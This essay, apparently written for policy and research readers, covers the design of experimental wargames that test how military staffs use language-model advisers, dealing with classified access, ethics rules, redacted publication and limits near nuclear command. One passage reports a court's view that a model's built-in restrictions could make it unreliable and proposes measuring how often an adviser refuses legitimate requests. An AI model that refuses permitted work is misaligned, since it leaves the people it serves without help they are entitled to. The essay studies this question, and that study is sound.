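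## Who could run these studies, and access to classified systems

Measuring the effect of an adviser on escalation takes almost a thousand officers, and ideally they would use the model their own headquarters use. A university could design the experiment but would struggle to recruit the officers or get access to the model. A war college has the officers in its classrooms, but its researchers may not be free to publish what they learn.

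### Four kinds of access

A researcher may lack access to serving staff officers, real scenarios and procedures, or the model as a headquarters has set it up, or may lack the right to publish. An institution can have any one of these without the others.

Serving officers are the easiest to replace, at least in part. Researchers can recruit reservists or retired officers, although many retired officers left the military before headquarters began using language models. A study of online volunteers could badly overstate how much a staff relies on a model. In the aircraft experiment, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

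Public manuals describe much of how an American staff plans, so researchers can copy the procedures, but war plans and current intelligence are secret. An invented crisis can have as many messages and contradictions as a real one, but the players won't know the country as well. An officer who has worked on a real war plan for two years may see at once that a fuel figure is wrong, while players without that knowledge may miss it. An unclassified game may therefore exaggerate how many errors a staff lets through.

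A model used in a headquarters comes with instructions, an interface and a library of documents to search. A researcher with the commercial version usually has none of these. Elbaum and Panter more than halved a model's escalation score by adding fewer than 50 words to its prompt, so the missing parts could easily change the advice.

Whoever runs these studies needs the right to publish them. A secret study can still help the headquarters that paid for it, but outsiders can't check it or build on it. Serving officers and cleared contractors generally have to submit writing about their work for security review.

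### What the armed forces lack

Armed forces have the officers and plans needed for realistic studies, but they have often had old models. The Army War College's players were still using GPT-4o in July 2025, more than a year after its release. The Pentagon has since announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their AI on its classified networks. The announcement doesn't specify which versions the networks will get or how quickly they will be updated, so military users may still lag somewhat behind the latest releases.

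They also lack developers who can act on what a game reveals, as the War College found with Donovan. Meanwhile, Wilcox and Pfaff report that suppliers at a Pentagon conference in September 2025 complained that they could hardly get valid feedback from operational users. The college has been looking at cooperative research and development agreements, under which a government laboratory shares staff and facilities with a company but gives it no money. These agreements can keep some commercially valuable results confidential for up to five years, so the college might gain a developer's help but lose some of its freedom to publish.

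Experimental skill is scarce too. League and Dawson looked at wargames whose designers call them analytic, meaning experimental. In most cases, the designers had not adequately measured statistical significance, allowed for bias or run enough control games. League and Dawson put this down to limited resources. Universities have the same problem, as George Mason's game with two councils showed.

### Comparing the candidates

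The table gives rough judgements, since access varies from project to project.

| Institution | Serving officers | Real plans | The military's own model | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War colleges | Yes, as students | Some | Sometimes | After security review |
| Service laboratories | During exercises | Some | Often their own prototypes | After security review |
| US national laboratories | By arrangement | For some projects | By arrangement, or a local copy of another model | After security review |
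| Federally funded research centers | By arrangement | For their sponsor's projects | If the sponsor agrees | Often needs the sponsor's consent |
| Universities and think tanks | A few, or through a partner | No | No | Yes |
| AI developers | Rarely | Rarely | The model, but perhaps not the military's instructions and documents | Yes, with a commercial interest |
| Government AI institutes | By arrangement | By arrangement | The model, sometimes before release | Depends on agreements with developers |
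| Allied ministries | Their own | Their own | Their own | Under national rules |

War colleges come closest to having everything these studies need. Some also have people who can write the software. At the U.S. Naval War College, an Army major and a Marine major spent more than 300 hours coding a classified AI tool for wargames. But student officers soon move to other posts, and a two-year study needs someone who will be there throughout.

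Military service laboratories can test a model in a large field exercise. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes how the Army Research Laboratory brought COA-GPT, a system for drafting courses of action, to the Army's largest experimental exercise in July 2026. The exercise provides realistic conditions, but the laboratory is testing a system it built.

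Federally funded research centers, such as those that RAND runs, are private organisations that work mainly for government sponsors. Federal rules give them unusual access to government and company data and require them to avoid conflicts of interest, which makes them good candidates for designing the study and analysing its results. (The national laboratories that League and Dawson have in mind are legally such centers too, but they also have the computers and secure buildings.)

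Universities can do more than the table suggests if military colleges host their games, as some did for Schneider and colleagues. A lone researcher can do far less. One example is Rautenbach, a part-time doctoral student at the University of Leicester who uses experimental wargames to study AI decision support in nuclear crises.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models from several developers and knows how such tests go wrong, but it would need a defence ministry to supply the military staffs taking part. A US ally's defence ministry could run the whole study itself, though its officers may plan differently from Americans and its headquarters may use a different model.

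League and Dawson say their research programme would need large amounts of computing, national security information (some of it classified), access to senior leaders, and models that don't change during a study. To keep a model fixed, researchers must either work closely with the supplier or store the model on their own machines. They would use much of the computing to measure the models' biases instead of replaying games. Running one model a thousand times gives a precise estimate of how that model behaves, but researchers have to compare it with something else to detect its bias.

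Few institutions have all of this, so League and Dawson propose that wargaming centers, universities, AI developers and the national laboratories work together. The case for a consortium is sound, though their own laboratory stands to benefit from one. Their list needs some changes for a study of human teams. Computing matters less, because an hour-long game with one adviser uses little of it. Ordinary staff officers matter more than senior leaders, because they read the model's output first.

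Storing the model locally also makes it easier to meet security rules, but League and Dawson concede that researchers could not then use the most advanced models, which may be the ones decision-makers use. Researchers would have to compare the local model with the commercial one before claiming that their results apply to a real headquarters.

The Army has already brought together many of the right organisations. ExecutiveGov reports that the Army's second AI tabletop exercise included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, with support from a think tank and West Point's cyber institute. The Army wanted capabilities it could test within 30 to 90 days, but a controlled study takes longer, and its findings may be unwelcome to all of the companies.

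### Two arrangements that have worked

The Air Force held DASH 3 at an unclassified site in downtown Las Vegas. Henley reports that Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commands the squadron based there, said the series is "intentionally a low barrier for entry" on classification so that allies can join. DASH 3 also included six industry teams and a wing of the Air Force Research Laboratory that specialises in human performance. A classified event probably could not have brought all of them together so easily.

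Yet the Air Force hasn't published the assisted operators' scores. Low classification removes one obstacle to publishing them, but someone still has to decide to release them.

By contrast, the Army War College's game in May 2025 ran for a week at the secret level, and its organisers then described the model's faults in public. They could do this because a statement such as "it guesses movement times" reveals nothing about the war plan. After the July game, Wilcox and Metcalf even published a player's remark about trusting the machine. Both games show that findings about how officers use a model can often be made public, even when they come from classified work. Wilcox and Pfaff wrote that the college would run a strategic game in spring 2026 for the new Western Hemisphere Command, partly to set standards for judging such systems.

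### An unclassified study with a classified repeat

One design would combine the two arrangements. Researchers would run the main study unclassified, with enough teams to measure the adviser's effect, and then run a smaller version on a classified network to test whether the results hold under more realistic conditions.

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory offers a partial precedent. Its SAGE tool uses language models to play any part in a policy crisis, including the staff who advise a human player. Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* (2025) quotes James Miller, a former Pentagon official at the laboratory, who said the move to top-secret networks would be "somewhat straightforward". If so, researchers could run the same game at both classification levels. The article reports no such comparison, and the laboratory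 was mostly offering the tool for training and brainstorming.

Before recruiting participants, researchers could give the same few hundred prompts to the commercial model and to the version on the classified network. If the first recommended escalation in 60% of runs and the second in 30%, the unclassified study would be testing the wrong model. The researchers could publish how often the two versions agreed while keeping the classified prompts and answers secret.

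A simple repeat would change both the model and the scenario, so nobody would know which one caused any difference in the results. Adding an intermediate group that changes only one of them would separate their effects.

| Group | Scenario | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A | Invented | Commercial version |
| B | Invented | Version on the classified network |
| C | Based on a real plan | Version on the classified network |

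If the adviser's effect differs between A and B, the cause is probably the way the military has set up the model. If it differs between B and C, the cause is probably the scenario. Researchers should draw all three groups from the same pool of cleared officers, assign them at random, and run games with and without the model in each group.

A small repeat of a study on a classified network could miss a large difference in the model's benefit. Suppose that 32 teams in an unclassified study play once with the model and once without, and their plans score half a standard deviation higher with it. Then 16 cleared teams do the same on the classified network and show the same benefit. If a team's two scores correlate at 0.5, as in the earlier illustration, the margin of error on the second result is about half a standard deviation, so the true benefit could be anywhere from about zero to about one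 standard deviation. The two results would have to differ by about 0.6 standard deviations for researchers to be confident that the difference was real.

One matching result is therefore weak evidence that the unclassified study predicts the classified one. A better test would be to register several predictions in advance, including both increases and decreases. For example, researchers might predict from the unclassified study that links to sources reduce the number of errors a team accepts, and that a model which writes the first plan narrows the options a team considers. Someone guessing the direction of five unrelated effects would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. If the predictions came true, researchers could do most later work unclassified and return to the classified network when the model or its instructions changed. If they failed, the armed forces would have a good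 reason to pay for larger classified studies.

### Rules on research with service members

In the United States, most of this research is covered by the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human participants, and Defense Department Instruction 3216.02, which adds protections for service members. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board, normally examines the plan. When a university does the work with Pentagon money, a defence official also reviews the board's approval.

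The rules apply to work meant to produce general knowledge, so a wargame that a college runs purely to teach its students may fall outside them. The same game becomes research if the organisers set out to publish general findings from it, so they need to decide before play begins whether they intend to. The Army War College, for example, obtained legal and review-board approval for a test of an AI adviser in a seminar, according to its online journal, War Room (2024).

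The Pentagon's instruction forbids superiors from influencing whether their subordinates take part. This complicates studies of staffs, because a staff is a chain of command. If a colonel volunteers for the game, the colonel's captains may feel they can't refuse. Researchers could recruit officers one by one and form teams of strangers, but those teams would lack the habits of people who work together every day. They might also be quicker, or slower, to challenge the person in command.

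Seeded errors are also a problem because they deceive participants. The Common Rule exempts some brief and harmless behavioural experiments from full review, but an experiment that misleads participants about its purpose qualifies only if they agree in advance to being misled. Warning them that the model may contain seeded errors would make them unusually suspicious. A general statement that the researchers will conceal part of the study's purpose would probably satisfy the rule without mentioning the model, though the review board would have to decide.

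Officers could also worry that ordering a needless strike in a game would hurt their chances of promotion. Researchers should keep names out of the data and promise that no commander will see an individual's results. Without that promise, players may act more cautiously than they would in a crisis.

### When the sponsor or supplier tests its own tool

Scale AI calls the war colleges' experiments "small and disconnected" and wants a "force-wide surge in experimentation" with common standards and rigorous evaluation. The description is fair, but Scale AI also makes Donovan, the system that the Army War College tested. MP-IDSA's *Generative AI and Military Applications* describes how the Marine Corps School of Advanced Warfighting had a Scale AI team adapt a planning exercise to see how language models could help. The same team trained the model for the exercise. Even an honest team in that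 position will tend to write an exercise that suits its model.

Sponsors also have an interest in what these studies find. The War Department says it wants an "AI-first fighting force", and the dean who praised the Naval War College's two majors said their work served a priority of the Secretary of War. An officer whose study found that the adviser made decisions worse would be reporting bad news about a declared priority. At DASH 3, the squadron that helped run the experiment also entered a team of its own developers.

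The remedy is to divide the work between the supplier and a separate evaluator. The supplier has to provide the model, keep its version fixed and explain its settings. The evaluator should write the scenario, choose the seeded errors and score the plans. Neither the supplier nor the sponsor should be able to stop publication because the result is unwelcome. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a reasonable standard for choosing evaluators. They need expertise in how tests of models can fail, should hold no equity in the company, and should not depend on it financially. For a military study, they should not depend financially on the sponsor either, which will be hard to arrange when the Pentagon funds most of the researchers with clearances.

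### How access changed in 2026

After a contract dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in a separate case about a parallel designation. The ruling allows the Pentagon to keep Anthropic out of military contracts (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

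The judges split two to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence to conclude that Claude's built-in restrictions, together with the unresolved contract dispute, could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge thought the law did not treat a contractor as that kind of risk for openly enforcing its restrictions. Judge Lin's ruling remained in effect, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

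Because of the dispute, the published accounts of officers working with Claude, from the Army's staff college and US Forces Japan, now describe a model that the Pentagon has been replacing. The dispute also raises the question of how reliable a restricted model is, which an assisted-team study could measure by recording how often the adviser refuses a legitimate request and what the team does next. A refusal might delay a staff by ten minutes or prompt someone to ask whether the request was wise.

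The government has meanwhile gained earlier access to new models. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a presidential order asks companies to share previews of powerful models before release. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, puts the window at up to 30 days. That is long enough to put thousands of crisis prompts to a model but far too short to recruit and run human teams. The tests also have another purpose, which is to measure how well models can hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

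The White House finished the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the text was unpublished. Conner, writing in October, could not tell which models the framework covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release details. Until it is clear whether companies can share covered models with foreign governments, a study with allied teams would be safer using a model already on sale.

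Researchers can lose access even to a commercially available model. Conner reports that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, 19 days later. Any experiment running on them would have been interrupted. A locally stored model would have kept working, and that reliability may justify using a less capable model.

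### Publishing with parts removed

A classified study may have to withhold some of its evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offers one example of how to do this openly in its 2026 study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models.

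Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and say whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

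The arrangement let METR publish criticism. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wanted fewer cuts but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all.

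Still, readers have to trust METR on the central estimate. Anthropic also had means of control other than redaction. Halfway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and other work, before METR had reached a conclusion about it. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A military sponsor would have the same powers, and could punish a researcher more severely by withdrawing a clearance.

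Researchers could negotiate better terms before the first game. They should publish the planned measurements at the start, so that everyone can see if the sponsor drops one. They could also give the full data to a second cleared team that does not work for the sponsor, and publish whether that team reached the same result. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress obtain METR's full report, and Congress's defence committees could likewise receive the full version of a military study.

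The main result may itself be sensitive. If 60% of American staffs accepted a certain kind of false report from their model, an enemy would want to know. To protect the result, the researchers could set a threshold before the study, such as a rise of 10 percentage points in accepted errors, and publish only whether the increase exceeded it. The exact figure and the wording of the false report would stay on the classified network.

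## Which results would change policy

A result is relevant to policy if it would lead a named official to choose differently. Suppose a study finds that staffs accept more false reports when they have a model adviser. If the general in charge of a headquarters planned to let the staff use a model but forbade it after reading the study, the result was relevant to that general. It would not be relevant to a general who would install the model regardless, though it might still matter to a member of Congress.

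Before recruiting any players, researchers can ask officials which results would change policy. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists questions for people who must approve an AI system on the strength of a safety case. Its example is a coding agent, but the questions would also suit a general. Officials say which claims they could remove without changing their decision, how they would decide if the system's use were extended, and what would be lost by refusing or delaying approval. The last question is easy to forget, but if an adviser helps staffs catch false reports, a headquarters without it will make mistakes it could have avoided.

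The answers also show how precise a study has to be. Suppose a commander would accept up to 5 extra bad orders in 100 in return for plans that arrive two hours sooner. If a study's margin of error is 10 either way, a finding of 20 extra bad orders settles the matter, but a finding of 2 doesn't, because the true number could be above or below 5.

Model-only studies have already reached policymakers. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) is a policy brief on one such wargame, which couldn't measure how often a human staff would take a model's advice.

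### Rules that leave room for evidence

Kahn (2025) explains in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that American policy on military AI calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase keeps people responsible for what a system does but doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate. An officer who glances at a model's summary and one who spends an hour challenging it might both claim to comply.

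Kahn thinks merely putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. More human control isn't always safer. Navy F/A-18 pilots, for example, keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer does the job more reliably. But engineers can test a catapult launch repeatedly, which they can't do with advice about an unprecedented crisis.

The United States launched the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI to reduce the risk of automation bias. Kahn notes that the draft text from the UN talks on autonomous weapons also mentions this bias.

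The declaration leaves open which training works, and a study could help answer that. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, but nobody has shown that their training was the reason. Researchers could randomly assign officers to different courses and count how often each group accepts wrong advice. If no course helped, states would have to reduce the risk in another way, such as by changing the software or the staff's procedures.

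The rules on AI and nuclear weapons concern who makes the decision. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), section 1638 of the 2025 defence authorisation act calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Presidents Biden and Xi also agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. A president who read a model's recommendation and then ordered a launch would seem to comply with both the act and the agreement.

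The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to speed up the military's use of AI and presents adoption as a race, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

### Seven open decisions

The table lists decisions that were still open at the end of 2026. The American official or body likely to make each decision is in brackets.

| Decision | Result favouring wider use | Result favouring restriction | Result that would change nothing |
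|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to field an adviser for a given task (the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer) | Assisted teams catch more false reports than teams with a search tool, in the same time | Assisted teams act on more false reports than unassisted teams | The model alone scores higher than unassisted teams |
| What it may recommend (the headquarters' commander) | Teams that receive a complete plan still consider several options, and their final plans are better | Teams that receive a complete plan stop looking for others and miss its flaws | The model chooses force more often than people do |
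| Whether staff must form a view first (the headquarters' chief of staff) | Teams that go straight to the model catch just as many errors | Teams that write down their own view first catch many more errors | Teams that write down a view first feel more confident |
| How much time checking must get (the headquarters' commander) | Teams catch as many errors in 5 minutes as in 50 | Teams miss many more errors when they have less than 15 minutes | Teams with a later deadline do better, but had longer for every part of the task |
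| Training (the heads of the military schools) | After a short course, officers reject more bad advice and still accept good advice | Trained officers accept as many errors as untrained ones | Officers enjoy the course and rate it as useful |
| Procurement tests (the Pentagon's AI and testing offices) | Models that pass a cheap automated test also lead human teams to make fewer errors | Test scores don't predict how teams perform | A supplier's model does well on problems its own staff prepared |
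| Limits near nuclear command (the president and Congress) | Assisted teams recognise more false warnings and miss no more real ones | Assisted teams recommend more launches after false warnings | A model playing a president launches |

Much of the best-known evidence belongs in the last column because it doesn't measure what a staff does with advice. Examples are the Air Force tool's 97% rate of viable plans and the use of nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games.

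Even a result from the other columns may need adjusting before an official uses it. Suppose an adviser helps teams recognise 10% more of the real attacks in a game but also makes them believe 5% more of the false alarms. If half the warnings in the game are real, that looks like a good trade. But if only 5 in 100 warnings are real outside the game, then for every 200 warnings, teams would recognise one more real attack and believe nine or ten more false alarms. An official would need both error rates and an estimate of the share of warnings that are real.

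A study that varied how long teams had to check a model's advice could quickly help a commander set a minimum time. Rautenbach cites six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who described approving targets from the Lavender system after as little as 20 seconds, though their account remains largely unverified. If teams in the study accepted 45% of the model's errors with 2 minutes to check, 25% with 10 minutes and 23% with 30, a ten-minute minimum would give most of the reduction in accepted errors.

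The cheapest option for procurement is an automated test. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* proposes a benchmark for testing models before armed forces use them in decision support. Researchers could give several of the tested models to human teams and check whether teams made better decisions with the higher-scoring models. If they did, buyers could test each new version in days. If they didn't, buyers could infer little from a good score about safety in a headquarters, and would have to pay for war games with human players.

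### Limits near nuclear command

A model may influence a nuclear decision by shaping the staff reports on which a leader's judgement depends. AI Frontiers argues that political leaders would never hand such a decision to a machine, or blindly follow its advice against their own judgement, and that is probably true of most leaders. But it also observes that leaders tend to settle on the first ideas they hear in a crisis, and that new hypersonic weapons could cut the time for verifying an attack and choosing a response from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to less than 10.

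In February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 60 people from government, industry and research to discuss these risks. They noted that parts of the nuclear command system already use AI, and thought using it for decision support could be extremely risky. The resulting report offers policy options for discussion, including explicit limits on AI in launch-related functions and a special testing regime that would cover how people and AI perform together. An assisted-team study is the natural way to test that joint performance.

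One panellist argued that delay can calm a nuclear crisis because it leaves time for diplomacy. If so, finding that a model halves the time to a decision would support using it for moving fuel but raise concerns about using it in a nuclear alert.

Games can more easily justify a limit on using language models near nuclear command than justify lifting one. If 100 assisted teams faced a false warning and none recommended a launch, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If none of 1,000 teams did, it could still be as high as about 0.3%, which is far too high for a decision that could kill millions. But about 50 teams per group would be enough to detect a large harmful effect, such as advice raising the share of teams that launched from 9% to 31%, roughly the difference in the nuclear-warning experiment. Lower-risk uses that the federation lists, such as maintenance, don't need the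 same standard of proof.

### Rautenbach's case and the lesson of Proud Prophet

Rautenbach argues that experimental wargames are the best way to get evidence on AI advice in nuclear crises. There are hardly any real cases to study, the information is incomplete and the right answer is rarely obvious. Simplified games let researchers repeat a crisis dozens or hundreds of times. Rautenbach wants governments and funders to pay for many more games and to use the results in regular reviews of national policy. Regular reviews are a good idea because a finding about one model may not hold for the next. But hundreds of games with serving officers would be very hard to arrange.

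Rautenbach opens with Proud Prophet, a secret 1983 US wargame that is said to have helped shift US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. It is a useful test of whether games change policy at all, though Rautenbach acknowledges that it was not an experimental wargame.

War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy* describes a war game in which several hundred people played around the clock for 12 days, spread over seven weeks. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, secretly made the main American decisions through stand-ins. They followed NATO's existing doctrine, which allowed for limited nuclear strikes if a conventional defence failed. The Soviet side answered each strike instead of stopping, and the game ended in general nuclear war with half a billion dead.

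Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, reports that Weinberger and Vessey then discarded several ideas, including early use of nuclear weapons and launch on warning, which means firing missiles before the enemy's have landed. The declassified report on the game is heavily redacted and does not give the game's findings or their implications for policy. The evidence that the game changed policy comes largely from later accounts by people who were involved.

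Some of the policy change attributed to Proud Prophet came before the game. In April 1982, President Reagan declared that "A nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* connects his change of tone to a political backlash. That year, Reagan's aides also arranged a briefing on the nuclear war plan, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, and there was a nuclear exercise called IVY LEAGUE. Any of these could have influenced policy without Proud Prophet.

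Presidential guidance did not change until long after the game. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 13*, which Reagan signed in 1981, stated that in a nuclear war "the United States and its Allies must prevail". President Clinton replaced it in November 1997. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Drops Doctrinal Committment to Winning Protracted Nuclear War* (1997) reports that Robert Bell, a White House official, confirmed that the Pentagon no longer had orders to be able to win a protracted nuclear war.

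The record on launch on warning does not support the claim either. The National Security Archive (2019) shows that under Reagan's directive the United States would not rely on it irrevocably but would leave the Soviets unsure whether it would be used, and that successive presidents kept the ability to launch promptly. The 1997 guidance continued both parts of that policy.

Vessey's later views are mixed. He and the other members of the Commission on Integrated Long-Term Strategy endorsed its report, *Discriminate Deterrence* (1988). *Discriminate Deterrence* still called for the ability to carry out "discriminate nuclear strikes" if necessary to stop a massive invasion, but it also called for stronger conventional forces and warned against relying on threats that would bring about America's own destruction. These positions fit the lesson about early use better than the lesson that limited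 nuclear war is impossible.

Proud Prophet probably changed what two powerful officials thought. The public documents don't show that it changed national policy, although it could have changed lower-level plans. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy Guidance* notes that officials updated those plans regularly between 1981 and 1997. An unredacted report on the game, together with the war plans from the following two years, might show whether the game changed them.

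The game was also weak evidence for the lesson Weinberger drew from it. Americans played the Soviet side, using Soviet war plans as American experts understood them, and there was no comparison group. If those players had accepted a ceasefire after the first nuclear strikes, Weinberger might have come away believing that limited nuclear war worked. The game's history is a better reason to have the defense secretary play than to trust the result of a single game.

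### A safety case for the wargame

A wargame can impress officials and still mislead them. A working group on wargame validity, cited by Epstein, similarly defines an invalid game as one that seems sound but deceives the person relying on it. Language models add new ways for this to happen. In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) called for safety research because armed forces were already drawing insights from games that used language models.

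In *Position*, Matlin and Mark Riedl go further, arguing that no such game should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit. They worry that a model's words can determine both what a player attempts and what then happens in the simulated world.

They name five dangers: decision laundering, opaque adjudication, role collapse, escalation through adjudication and a failure of strategic imagination. In a study of advisers, decision laundering might mean that a general presents a model's plan as the staff's conclusion. Adjudication would be opaque if nobody could reconstruct why the model acting as umpire let a blockade succeed. The umpire could also cause escalation by repeatedly describing the enemy as enraged. Roles might collapse if one model played both the adviser and the enemy and reasoned the same way in each role. Imagination would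 fail if nobody considered any option that the model had not mentioned.

A careful assisted-team study would already contain much of the material for a safety case. Fixed messages, complete logs and a pinned version of the model let outsiders check what each team saw. Scoring the teams' plans before adjudication keeps the umpire from affecting the main result. If the game continues after scoring, researchers should follow Stephen Downes-Martin's advice, which Epstein also reports, and analyse the umpires' behaviour as they would the players'. The safety case should also state which tasks and models the results cover, so that an official doesn't use a logistics study to approve advice on air strikes.

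Matlin and Riedl's demand is right for a game that would settle a decision, but too strict for one that only suggests ideas, because staff can check those ideas elsewhere. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* calls for more people to use models in wargames so that foreign policy draws on more diverse ideas. Officials would also have to hold other evidence, such as suppliers' demonstrations and commanders' anecdotes, to a similar standard. If only careful studies needed a safety case, the weakest evidence would have the most influence.

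### Ignored results, new models and rivals

Officials may ignore a result they don't like, or never hear of it. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Wargaming Needs AI. The Department of War Isn't Ready*, today's wargames have little impact and little connection to doctrine. It describes a typical game in which the invited generals and under secretaries send substitutes. Asking an official to state in advance what would change their mind makes a result harder to dismiss, though it can't force anyone to act. Findings about procedure depend less on senior officials. A brigade commander who learned that source notes help a staff catch false reports could require them the next day.

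Models will also change before many studies finish. Suppose the current model makes an error in 10% of its summaries and teams act on 30% of those errors, so 3% of summaries lead to a mistake. Its successor makes an error in 4% of summaries, but teams have come to trust it and act on 60% of its errors. The share of summaries that lead to a mistake then falls by only 20%, to 2.4%, even though the model makes 60% fewer errors.

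Researchers can keep their results useful for longer by testing a procedure with two or more models. Suppose that having teams write down their own view before seeing the model's advice cut the share of its errors they acted on from 30% to 20% with an old model and from 60% to 40% with a new one. The procedure would have reduced that share by a third in both cases. A commander could then keep the procedure when the next model arrived, and researchers could check it with a smaller study. It might still fail if the new system worked very differently, for example by sending orders itself.

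Competition is the hardest of these problems. AI Frontiers describes governments that fear falling permanently behind in AI, and such a government may field advisers whatever a study finds. It would still have to choose how its staffs use them. If a ten-minute check prevented many mistakes without delaying the commander's decision, a government could adopt it without falling behind a rival. And if an adviser made staffs worse at recognising false reports, a government would have no reason to field it just because a rival had.
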